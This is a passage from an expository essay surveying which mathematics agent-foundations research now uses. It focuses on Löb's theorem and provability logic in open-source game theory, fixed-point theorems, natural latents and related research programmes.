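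The results look like those of learning theory, not logic. For an agent that plays T episodes in an environment with finitely many states, an earlier bound grew as T to the power ⅔, and Appel and Kosoy prove one that grows as √T. For a million episodes, these factors are 10,000 and 1,000. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well. The proofs use distances between probability distributions and a forecasting method that imitates a prediction market.

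In infra-Bayesianism, the general theory behind this work, each element of a belief has an offset as well as probabilities, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains. The offset is a fixed amount that the agent adds to the expected reward. After an observation, it accounts for the reward that the agent expected in situations the observation has ruled out.

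Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* covers computational complexity, functional analysis, probability, information theory, game theory and category theory, and then several books and papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning. She uses it with the researchers she mentors and keeps it more or less up to date. It contains no textbook on mathematical logic and nothing on provability. The nearest item is an introduction to the lambda calculus, a formal theory of functions. *Logical Induction* appears only as bonus material. Readers are sure to meet Löb's theorem only in *Embedded Agency*, which the list includes under agent foundations.

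When Kosoy offered to mentor fellows in 2026, she expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. She required experience proving original theorems and treated familiarity with the fields on her list as a bonus. Someone who has spent months on GL would have practised writing proofs, but would still have nearly all of those fields left to learn.

### Concepts that two minds can share

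*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies when two minds can translate between their concepts. Two people, or a person and an AI system, may predict exactly the same observations but explain them in completely different ways. The paper looks for conditions under which one mind can be sure that the other's explanation contains the same concept.

Their setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between them with a latent variable, a quantity that appears in the agent's model but that nobody observes directly. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

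- *Mediation.* Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Their standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas. The temperature is a natural latent because one can work it out from either X₁ or X₂, and given the temperature, neither reveals anything more about the other.

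The main theorem is that any variable M that satisfies mediation determines any variable N that satisfies redundancy. The proof is short if the conditions hold exactly.

1. By redundancy, N can be calculated from X₁ by some function f₁ and from X₂ by some function f₂.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given M too.
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are both equal to N, and a quantity that is independent of itself can't vary.
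4. So given M, N has only one possible value, which means that M determines N.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, then any latent variable Bob uses to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂ must determine hers. Conversely, only natural latents give this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂, or he could use X₂. The guarantee must cover both choices, so each observable must determine Alice's variable by itself, which is the redundancy condition.

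For example, two newspapers might print the result of the same football match, each alongside its own unrelated crossword. The result is a natural latent, and Alice uses it as her concept. Bob might instead use the entire first newspaper to explain what the two have in common. His explanation includes more than it needs to, but Alice can still read the result from it. If Alice had included the first newspaper's crossword in her concept and Bob had used the second newspaper, translation would fail because the second newspaper doesn't contain that crossword.

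Exact natural latents are rare. If two coins match 90 per cent of the time but can land in any combination, the only facts that each coin determines with certainty are those that never vary, and these don't explain why the coins usually match. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove approximate versions of their theorems, measuring the errors by entropy and KL divergence, two standard quantities in information theory. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which face came up more often in each. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the answer will almost certainly be the same for both batches. That answer is approximately redundant, so the coin's bias approximately determines it.

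The theorems assume that both agents make the same predictions about the chosen observables and divide those observables up in the same way, so they don't settle whether an AI system's concepts will match ours. Checking these assumptions requires probability and information theory. The agents in the theorems don't reason about proofs or about themselves, and knowing Löb's theorem wouldn't make any step easier.

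Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) recommends courses in a broad range of subjects, including linear algebra, convex optimisation, causality, information theory, algorithms, biology and economics. Wentworth argues that the first exposure or two to a subject brings most of the benefit, because one learns what tools exist and can look up the details later. For self-reference, Wentworth recommends Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book on Gödel's theorem and related ideas, and says it has no known substitute. Wentworth evidently considers self-reference important, but recommends an informal treatment of it.

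Sam Eisenstat's condensation is a related theory of concepts. It treats a set of concepts roughly as a filing system, in which information shared by several observations goes into its own file. A good system lets one reconstruct any group of observations without reading much that is irrelevant to them. Like Wentworth and Lorell, Eisenstat aims to show that different minds that organise information well will end up with corresponding concepts. The theory measures information by entropy, so its prerequisites are similar to theirs.

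### Finding the order of events

Garrabrant, who led the work on *Logical Induction*, turned to a different problem in 2021 with finite factored sets. They provide a way to use probabilities alone to infer which of two variables comes first. The usual methods represent causes as arrows between variables and generally need at least three variables to determine the direction of any arrow.

A partition divides a finite set of possible outcomes into groups, as "first coin heads" and "first coin tails" divide the outcomes of two tosses. A factorisation is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one group from each always leaves exactly one outcome. For two coins, let X be the result of the first, Y the result of the second, and Z whether they match. Any two of these form a factorisation, because any two values determine the third.

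The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If the factors are X and Z, the history of X contains only X, while the history of a variable Y that depends on both factors contains X and Z. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. Orthogonal variables are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another.

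Suppose the first coin (X) lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the second (Y) matches it 90 per cent of the time, whatever the first one shows. Then X is independent of whether the coins match (Z), but Y depends on both X and Z. If we assume that the independence comes from orthogonality and isn't a numerical coincidence, we can show that X comes before Y.

1. X and Z are orthogonal, so their histories have no factor in common.
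2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of Z.
3. By line 1, none of these factors is in the history of Z, so they are all in the history of Y.
4. By the same argument with X and Z exchanged, the history of Y also contains the history of Z, so it is larger than the history of X.

So the first coin comes before the second. We could infer this from just two variables, X and Y, because we also considered Z, which we can construct from them. Garrabrant's main theorem extends the link between orthogonality and independence to cases where we know the value of a third variable.

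Garrabrant knows the Löbian work well, but he built the theory of finite factored sets from partitions, simple combinatorics and probability. A newcomer could learn the definitions in an afternoon. A later generalisation, factored space models, requires more probability theory, but neither version uses a proof predicate.

### Dovetail and the mathematics of world models

Dovetail is a research group led by Altair and Alfred. Many of its questions concern optimisation, which *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the space of possible states. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a simple example, since it ends up in nearly the same place wherever it starts. An agent does something similar in many environments, and Altair would like to prove that it can do so only if it builds a model of the environment it is in.

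Dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time under a fixed rule, is the natural framework for these questions. Altair also relies on probability and on computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't calculate. A course in computability would introduce a newcomer to Gödel-style diagonal arguments, though not usually to GL.

Altair's agenda leaves out functional decision theory and game theory, the areas where MIRI used provability logic most, partly because MIRI had already explored them fairly thoroughly. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* also says the group isn't working on provably safe AI or formally verified software. The group hopes to turn arguments about the dangers of AI into theorems and to find general features of a system's design that make it safe.

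For its 2026 fellowship, Dovetail listed dynamical systems, probability, information theory, algorithmic information theory, measure theory and ergodic theory as its main fields. It named four more that interested its leaders but that they knew less well, including abstract algebra and reinforcement learning theory. Neither group included logic. Applicants had to be ready for graduate-level mathematics research, but they needed no particular knowledge beyond that. The organisers said they were looking for "mathematical maturity".

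They also warned that new members need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how its ideas bear on the research problems. Altair's *report and retrospective on the dovetail fellowship* estimated about three months. Members of that earlier fellowship chose to read together about natural latents, factored space models and, from a textbook, singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how statistical models learn. Their choices are better evidence of what people in the field now find useful than an official syllabus would be, although there were only five members.

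### Where courses still teach Löb's theorem

Training programmes mostly leave the choice of mathematics to individual mentors. MATS previously ran an agent foundations stream under Kosoy, whose page, *Agent foundations*, lists computational learning theory and algorithmic information theory as tools. In 2026 MATS offered a theoretical stream on heuristic arguments, which estimate or explain mathematical quantities without fully proving them. It calls for mathematical maturity and a strong undergraduate's background in mathematics, physics or computer science.

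PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that support AI alignment research, announced a joint six-week residency for 2026. They describe its subject broadly as applied mathematics and AI alignment, and pair participants with mentors who have connected deep mathematics with machine learning experiments. Given that emphasis, provability logic is unlikely to feature prominently, though a mentor could still choose it. The agent foundations guide of the Moonshot Alignment Program begins with AIXI and the ways it fails for realistic agents. It presents the field as drawing on theoretical computer science, decision theory, philosophy of mind and computational neuroscience.

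Löb's theorem is still taught in at least one recent course. Grigoryan (2026) covers it in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, a chapter of lecture notes on artificial general intelligence. Students are to derive the theorem from the diagonal lemma, then specify an agent, a successor and a safety claim and trace why the agent can't prove the claim. In another exercise, they are to read *Logical Induction* and explain how probabilistic reasoning avoids the obstacle.

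In the chapter, Grigoryan also rejects the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorems rule out mechanical intelligence. Penrose held that people can see the truth of a Gödel sentence that a machine can't prove. But people can see this only for systems they can examine from outside, and a machine can do the same for systems weaker than its own. This reply is a good use of basic knowledge and doesn't require GL, its models or its fixed-point theorem.

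### Garrabrant's advice and the fixed-point theorems

Garrabrant gives the most explicit advice in favour of learning Löb's theorem. People often asked him what mathematics to study for agent foundations, and he gave two answers in *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018). He said that the introductory class in every subfield had helped him, while later classes had helped much less. He also said to "learn enough math to understand all fixed point theorems". He considered these answers very similar because fixed-point theorems occur all across mathematics.

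A fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged, so f(x) = x. The theorems of Löb, Kleene, Brouwer and Kakutani all concern something that depends on itself, and all involve the existence of a consistent solution, though they reach it in two very different ways.

Löb's and Kleene's theorems belong to the diagonal family. Francis William Lawvere found the common pattern in 1969, and nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* states it in terms of category theory. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates it with ordinary sets and functions. Let T be a set of descriptions, f(t, s) the result of applying description s to description t, and α any function from results to results.

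1. Define g(t) = α(f(t, t)). In other words, apply t to itself and then apply α.
2. Suppose some description s describes g, so that f(t, s) = g(t) for every t.
3. Apply s to itself. Then f(s, s) = g(s) = α(f(s, s)).

So f(s, s) is a fixed point of α. If α has no fixed point, the same steps show that g has no description. Negation, for example, has no fixed point, and using it as α gives Georg Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members.

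The diagonal lemma is the case where the descriptions are formulas with one free variable and the results are sentences, counting provably equivalent sentences as the same. To find a sentence equivalent to "C holds of this sentence", let α turn each sentence into the claim that C holds of its code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem is also a case, with programs as the descriptions. For any computable rule h that turns programs into programs, some program n behaves exactly like h(n). If h turns each program into one that prints the original's code, then n prints its own code. This is how CliqueBot can refer to its own text.

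This pattern supplies the self-referential sentence ψ used to prove Löb's theorem, but the rest of the proof depends on the three derivability conditions. Yanofsky derives the diagonal lemma but not Löb's theorem. He instead discusses "Löb's paradox", a close relative of Curry's paradox. The paradox doesn't arise in arithmetic because, as Alfred Tarski proved, no arithmetical formula expresses truth for all arithmetical sentences.

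Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems are topological. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a disc to itself has a fixed point, and the same holds for a line segment, a ball and similar shapes in higher dimensions. For the interval from 0 to 1, one can prove this with a graph, without applying a description to itself. The graph of a continuous function from the interval to itself starts on or above the line y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere.

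Shizuo Kakutani extended the result to functions whose values are convex sets instead of single points. The sentence L from the work on probabilistic self-trust, which is equivalent to "P(L) is below ½", shows why agent foundations needs this extension. L should have probability 1 if P(L) is below ½ and probability 0 otherwise, so the function from P(L) to the probability L should have has no fixed point. Suppose instead that the function's value at ½ is the whole interval from 0 to 1, which represents an agent that can't tell exactly which side of ½ its own probability is on. That interval contains ½, so P(L) = ½ is a fixed point.

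The example uses both families. The diagonal lemma supplies the troublesome sentence, and Kakutani's theorem supplies a probability for it. Christiano and his co-authors used Kakutani's theorem to find probabilities for all sentences at once, and the construction of reflective oracles uses it too. Logical inductors use Brouwer's theorem to find prices at which a trader can't make a significant profit that day. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) still uses the topological family. It aims to give each player in a game beliefs that don't rule out the strategies the other players will actually follow, when those strategies depend on the other players' beliefs about that player. A reflective oracle solves this problem by selecting a fixed point that all the players know.

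A diagonal argument constructs its fixed point explicitly, whereas Brouwer's theorem only guarantees that one exists. There may be many, with no principled way to choose between them. Games have the same difficulty, because Kakutani's theorem implies that a Nash equilibrium exists, but a game can have several.

Unusually, the fixed points of GL are unique up to provable equivalence, provided that every self-reference is inside a box. A third kind of fixed point, which Stefan Banach studied, is also unique. If a function always brings points closer together by at least some fixed proportion, then applying it repeatedly leads to its only fixed point. Calculating a match between modal agents is similar, because each step down the column of worlds settles the values at one more world. A student who knows only Löb's theorem and GL may therefore overestimate how often self-referential definitions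 have exactly one solution.

Deriving Brouwer's theorem from a diagonal argument with a reflective oracle connects the diagonal and topological families of fixed-point theorems, but the derivation is circular because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's. Yanofsky also notes that many fixed-point theorems don't fit the diagonal pattern.

Garrabrant's advice supports learning only a little provability logic. His exercises on diagonal arguments lead from Cantor's theorem through self-printing programs to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Löb's theorem and Tarski's theorem. They state the derivability conditions as facts the student can use. His other two exercise sets cover topological fixed points and fixed points found by iteration. He wrote that the mathematics goes little further than a first course in each subject. By the same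 reasoning, someone who has proved Löb's theorem would usually gain more from a first course in topology than from the later chapters of Boolos.

None of the programmes and courses in the table is mainly about programs that read one another's code. An entry of "none" is most reliable when it is based on the theorems themselves. If it is based only on a call for applicants, it could mean that the organisers are willing to teach whatever logic a project needs.

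| Programme or course | Provability logic needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Basic | The theorems of Appel and Kosoy don't use it. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* has no logic textbook but includes *Embedded Agency*, which uses Löb's theorem. |
| Natural latents | None | The proofs of Wentworth and Lorell use conditional independence and entropy. |
| Condensation | None | The theory uses entropy. |
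| Finite factored sets | None | The definitions and the main theorem use partitions and probability. |
| Dovetail | None | The 2026 call from Dovetail names ten fields of interest without logic and asks for mathematical maturity. |
| MATS stream on heuristic arguments | None | MATS asks for the mathematical background of a strong undergraduate. |
| Garrabrant's exercises | Basic | One exercise in the series that *Fixed Point Exercises* introduces is to prove Löb's theorem. |
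| Grigoryan's lecture notes | Basic | Grigoryan asks students to derive Löb's theorem and apply it to a self-modifying agent. |

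## Where is provability logic still used?

Provability logic is now used mainly in open-source game theory, the study of games whose players are programs that can read one another's code. The original versions of two such programs, FairBot and PrudentBot, need unlimited time to search for proofs. Later work limits the search so that a computer could in principle run such programs, which also changes the mathematics the field needs.

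### A limit on the length of proofs

Let FairBotₖ be a program that searches for a proof in PA, at most k characters long, that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Only finitely many texts are that short, so the search always ends.

FairBotₖ cooperates with its own copy when k, the limit on its proof search, is large enough. Most people expect it to defect, because each copy seems to need a proof about the other, which would have to contain a proof about the first, and so on until both reach the limit. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBotₖ would do. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, all of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

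The copies do cooperate if k is large enough. Critch proved this with a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length, for a form of PA that writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations. Each step of reasoning about proofs now has a cost:

- A proof of φ → χ with a characters and a proof of φ with b characters give a proof of χ with at most a + b + c characters, where c is a constant.
- If φ has a proof of at most k characters, PA can prove that it does in h(k) characters. The function h depends on how the system codes proofs.
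- Once PA has proved a statement about all numbers, applying it to a particular number k costs about log k more characters, which is the space needed to write k.

The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a computable limit f(k) on proof length that grows faster than h(C log k) for every constant C. Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then, for some threshold, PA proves that p(k) is true for every k above it.

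For FairBotₖ, p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k. The program's code shows that a short enough proof of p(k) would make both copies cooperate, so the theorem applies. This avoids the expected regress because PA proves one general statement about all limits. Applying that statement to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large k the resulting proof fits well within the limit.

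Critch extended this to pairs of different programs with different search limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and must search further when the opponent's code is longer.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published a list of open problems about such programs. Their name for FairBotₖ was DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also studied CupodBot, which defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. They couldn't determine what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot.

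Without a limit on proof length, anyone with a working knowledge of GL can calculate the result. Let p be "DupocBot cooperates" and q be "CupodBot cooperates". The equations are

p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□¬p.

At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so p is true and q is false. At world 1, □q is false because q is false at world 0, and □¬p is false because p is true at world 0. So p is false and q is true at world 1, and the same holds at every higher-numbered world, which means DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

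This doesn't settle the game with a limit on proof length. Each program's move in that game is the result of a finite calculation, so PA can always prove what the move is, given enough space. It is harder to determine whether the proof fits into k characters, and GL ignores proof length.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the problem without estimating any lengths. Its proof system is PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and an added axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which.

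1. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms treat them alike.
2. Exchanging the two actions in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code, and vice versa.
3. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. The exchange turns this into a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is exactly what CupodBot looks for. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
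4. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect although DupocBot had proved that it cooperates. This is impossible, because the system proves only truths.
5. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The result holds for every k, and the proof uses neither Löb's theorem nor modal logic. But the proof depends on the symmetry between the two constants and on a way of referring to programs that preserves this symmetry, so it settles the problem for this system but not for every extension of PA.

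Löb's theorem is more useful elsewhere in the paper, where it refutes an example from 2022. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, which seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects. Let d be "DIMCID defects" and e be "the opponent defects". The implication ¬d → e is equivalent to d ∨ e, so

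d ↔ □(d ∨ e).

If PA proves d, it also proves d ∨ e, which makes DIMCID defect. So PA proves □d → d, and by Löb's theorem it proves d. The bounded version of the theorem gives the same result for all large enough k, so DIMCID defects against everyone, including CooperateBot. This happens because an "if I cooperate" statement is automatically true of a program that doesn't cooperate. The same problem led an earlier agent to take $5 instead of $10. A reader who can calculate in GL could have found the mistake quickly, since the equation makes d true at every world.

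### When a program has to prove that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues could not determine the outcome of every match. In one undecided match, DupocBot plays CupodTrollBot, which defects if it proves that its opponent is CupodBot and otherwise cooperates. CupodTrollBot cooperates, because DupocBot is a different program. But DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove, in at most k characters, that CupodTrollBot's search for a proof of at most k characters fails.

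A program can't always prove this within the limit. For example, AntiBot checks every proof of k or fewer characters, cooperates if one proves that it defects, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. The system proves only truths, so AntiBot finds no such proof and defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of k or fewer characters.

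The undecided matches depend on an open problem about consistency. A contradiction implies every sentence, so if the system had a short proof of a contradiction, every search with a slightly higher limit would succeed. Proving that a search with limit k fails therefore also proves that no contradiction has a proof of roughly k characters. For any particular n, the system can prove that no proof of up to n characters ends in a contradiction by checking them all one by one, but the resulting proof would be enormous. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any such proof needs at least n^ε characters for some positive ε, but whether about n characters are enough is unknown. If DupocBot could find the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot, then about n characters would be enough.

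The same problem affects PrudentBot, the main improvement on FairBot from 2014. With unlimited search, PrudentBot uses the stronger theory PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a more realistic version with a search limit of k that uses a single system for both of its conditions. For large k, this version cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the necessary proofs of failure fit within the limit, and defects against both if they don't. Whether it cooperates therefore remains uncertain.

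Proof complexity, a separate branch of logic, studies how long proofs must be. Someone who wants to work on the remaining matches needs Löb's theorem but will probably gain more from proof complexity than from the advanced theory of GL.

### Checking the games in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues formalised all of this in Lean. Their development has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Readers need to check only ten definitions to trust the results, because Lean checks the proofs. For matches that depend on the consistency problem, the Lean theorem states that dependence explicitly.

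Duclaux and colleagues built their formalisation on the Lean library that Saitou and Noguchi used for Gödel's theorems. Anson Berns had already formalised the original modal agents in Lean, but with no limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues say theirs is the first formalisation, to their knowledge, that includes such a limit.

They used the results to study a game in which each player chooses one of eight programs or picks between them at random. The programs include CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and several that simulate their opponents. In every equilibrium where cooperation is certain, both players choose DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. In simulations of evolution, where programs that score above average become more common, every starting population ended in full cooperation. Under the other answer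 to the consistency problem, about 96 per cent did, so this conclusion depends much less on the open problem than PrudentBot's matches do.

They also relaxed the assumption that each player has a perfect copy of the other's code. Instead, each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing, and cooperates if the probability that it would cooperate with the real opponent is high enough. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. When programs required a probability of 80 per cent, all equilibria led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. They study this partly because cooperation is unwelcome between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. The thresholds depend on the eight programs and the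 measure of similarity between them, but the experiment shows that proof-based cooperation doesn't always require perfect information.

### How expensive is Löb's theorem?

Lionel Levine's September 2026 survey *Math for AI safety* invites mathematicians new to the field to contribute. Levine organizes the survey by branch of mathematics, starting with logic and game theory, and uses Löb's theorem to introduce logicians to the field. He derives FairBot's cooperation from the theorem, calls the result "deeply surprising", and presents it as the simplest case of a larger question about how AI systems might cooperate with one another and with people.

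If a proof system has a k-symbol proof of □P → P, then by Löb's theorem it also has a proof of P. Levine poses the open problem of finding the best possible bound on the length of the shortest such proof, in terms of k and the length of P. Even a polynomial bound for one standard system, with explicit constants, would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". More limited versions of the problem are to calculate a specific k above which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate, or to run a proof search in a weak system and record the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

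The Lean work provides part of what such a bound needs. Critch argued that h, the resources needed to prove that a proof exists, should grow only linearly in a well-designed system. Duclaux and colleagues prove that h in their system grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the bounded theorem, because any fixed power of log k eventually falls below k, but the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays above k until k passes about 10³². If h were actually anywhere near this bound, no physical computer could complete the search.

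The amount actually needed may be far lower, and nobody has calculated the threshold. Some of the arguments use Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a theory can prove any statement that holds in all its models but doesn't bound the proof's length. Levine's problem therefore remains open, and it is unusually well suited to a logician who wants to contribute without first studying machine learning.

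### Payor's lemma

Some researchers have tried to get cooperation from simpler logic. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) presents a lemma by James Payor, which states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. To prove the lemma, suppose PA proves □(□x → x) → x. Then each of the following lines is a theorem of PA.

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
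3. □(□x → x) → x, the supposition.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike Löb's theorem, Payor's lemma doesn't need D3 or the diagonal lemma. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, even the weakest. Most of these logics don't include Löb's axiom. But in PA the lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem, because line 4 is already the condition Löb's theorem requires.

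*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) explains the proof by taking x to mean that everyone in a group cooperates. The group is trustworthy, in a narrow sense, if it will cooperate whenever it verifies that it will (□x → x). By the lemma, if a group provably cooperates once it has verified its own trustworthiness, it does cooperate.

Critch applied the lemma to three agents, which may use different extensions of PA. Let x be "all three cooperate", and let □p now mean that all three systems prove p. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □x → x. If all three systems prove this, all three agents cooperate, so □(□x → x) → x. This version of □ still satisfies D1 and D2, so the lemma applies and all three cooperate. Critch estimates that the argument is about a third as long as one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

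The agents have to follow a different rule from FairBot's, however. A two-player version, A, cooperates with B if and only if PA proves that if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates:

A ↔ □(□A → B).

A commenter on Critch's post proved that no opponent can exploit A. If A cooperates, PA proves □A → B. By D3, PA also proves that it proves this, so it proves A and then □A. PA therefore proves B, and since PA is sound, B cooperates. Unlike the lemma, this proof uses D3.

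Calculating when A defects requires even more. Against DefectBot, the equation becomes A ↔ □¬□A, so A cooperates if PA proves that it cannot prove A's cooperation. PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable, so this rule does no harm, though another commenter thought it would be "selfless and self-destructive" for an agent to keep. The equation's solution in GL is A ↔ □⊥, and A defects. Payor's lemma therefore shortens proofs of cooperation, but working out how the same agent treats an opponent that defects still requires the standard theory.

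Part of the lemma's appeal is philosophical. A commenter who described coming up with the idea, evidently Payor, disliked Löbian cooperation because the agents don't cooperate by seeing that cooperation is possible and choosing it. Under the new rule, an agent supposes that its cooperation is provable and asks how its opponent would respond. This describes a choice more naturally, although "if" still has the defects it had in the $5 and $10 problem.

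*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) calls □x belief in x and □(□x → x) trust in that belief. Löb's theorem then means that trust in x leads to belief in x, and Payor's lemma means that if trust provably leads to x, one believes x.

It also appeals because it might extend to probability, where Löb's theorem fails. A probabilistic version could let agents cooperate when they are uncertain about each other. The extension isn't automatic, because D2 also fails if □x means "x has a probability of at least 90 per cent". An agent could be 90 per cent sure of x and 90 per cent sure of x → y, but only 80 per cent sure of y. The reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version only as a possibility. A version with limits on proof length also remains a sketch in the comments on Critch's post.

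### Simulating the opponent

A program can also predict its opponent by running the opponent's code. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld described one such program, εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, it simply cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the simulated move.

When two copies meet, each simulated program either stops, with probability ε, or starts another simulation. If ε is 0.01, the chain ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program cooperates and the others copy its move, so both players cooperate.

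Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. In the earlier version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot would score 1 + 2ε on average, or 1.02 if ε is 0.01, which is still less than the 2 that a cooperating program would score.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prefer simulation mainly because it can be used on programs that nobody understands. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its behavior, but one can still run it. Like proof search, simulation also avoids CliqueBot's dependence on the exact text of the opponent's code.

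Oesterheld's method fails with more than two players. If each program simulates two others, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the process may never finish. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always work either. In one of the paper's examples, player 1 can punish either player 2 or player 3 for defecting. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may only be punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation.

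Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε and treats them as earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game. To work out what happened in those rounds, the program simulates every player with some numbers removed from the front of the list. The simulated programs then have fewer earlier rounds to simulate, so the process ends.

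With a shared list, these programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could achieve together, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Without a shared list, the paper shows that simulation can't sustain every outcome that programs like CliqueBot can. But this limitation matters less in practice than the failure of proof search when the opponent is a neural network. For interactions between real AI systems, simulation currently looks more promising than proof.

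Other researchers have language models read the opponent's code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) represent each player's strategy as ordinary, readable code. A language model writes a strategy in response to the opponent's code and revises it using the resulting scores and software tests. They explain FairBot and Löb's theorem as background, but their method doesn't search for proofs. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first using language models this way in open-source games.

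### Self-improvement without provability logic

MIRI also applied Löb's theorem to self-modification, but recent work on the subject doesn't always need it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues use Kleene's recursion theorem to derive their limit on what gatekeepers can do. The result is close to Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

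Moser and colleagues also consider an easier task, in which a program only has to find one improvement in a series of proposals. This is also impossible in general, even if the program can read the code that generates the proposals, because a proposal can depend on which one the program will choose. They cite the Löbian obstacle and tiling agents only as related work.

Some gatekeepers accept an update only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, works this way. If its proof system is sound, such a gatekeeper never accepts a bad update, but it must miss infinitely many good ones. A computer can list all the updates that have proofs but not all the real improvements, because recognising an improvement may require knowing that the current program will run for ever without producing an answer.

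This argument needs only computability theory. The Löbian obstacle would arise if a gatekeeper of this kind had to approve a successor that relies on the same proof system, but Moser and colleagues don't pursue that question.

### The size of the literature

Very few papers depend on proofs about proofs. Cooper and colleagues cite four papers on Löbian programs. Adding the 2014 workshop paper by LaVictoire and colleagues and the new one by Duclaux and colleagues makes six papers by sixteen people. Even if these are only half the literature, about a dozen papers have appeared in twelve years.

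Researchers connected with MIRI wrote the early papers, and Critch, Dennis, Russell and Oesterheld wrote most of those that followed. The most recent comes from a new group, based mainly in Zürich, with funding from a new source, the Alignment Project, a programme of the UK's AI Security Institute. The research community is not yet large.

Some of the literature is informal and appears in online forums. The page for *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* lists later posts that link to it. Judging by their titles, six are mainly about Payor's lemma or proof-based cooperation. Three appeared in March 2023, within weeks of the original, and the other three between November 2023 and March 2026.

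## Does studying it sharpen thinking about self-reference?

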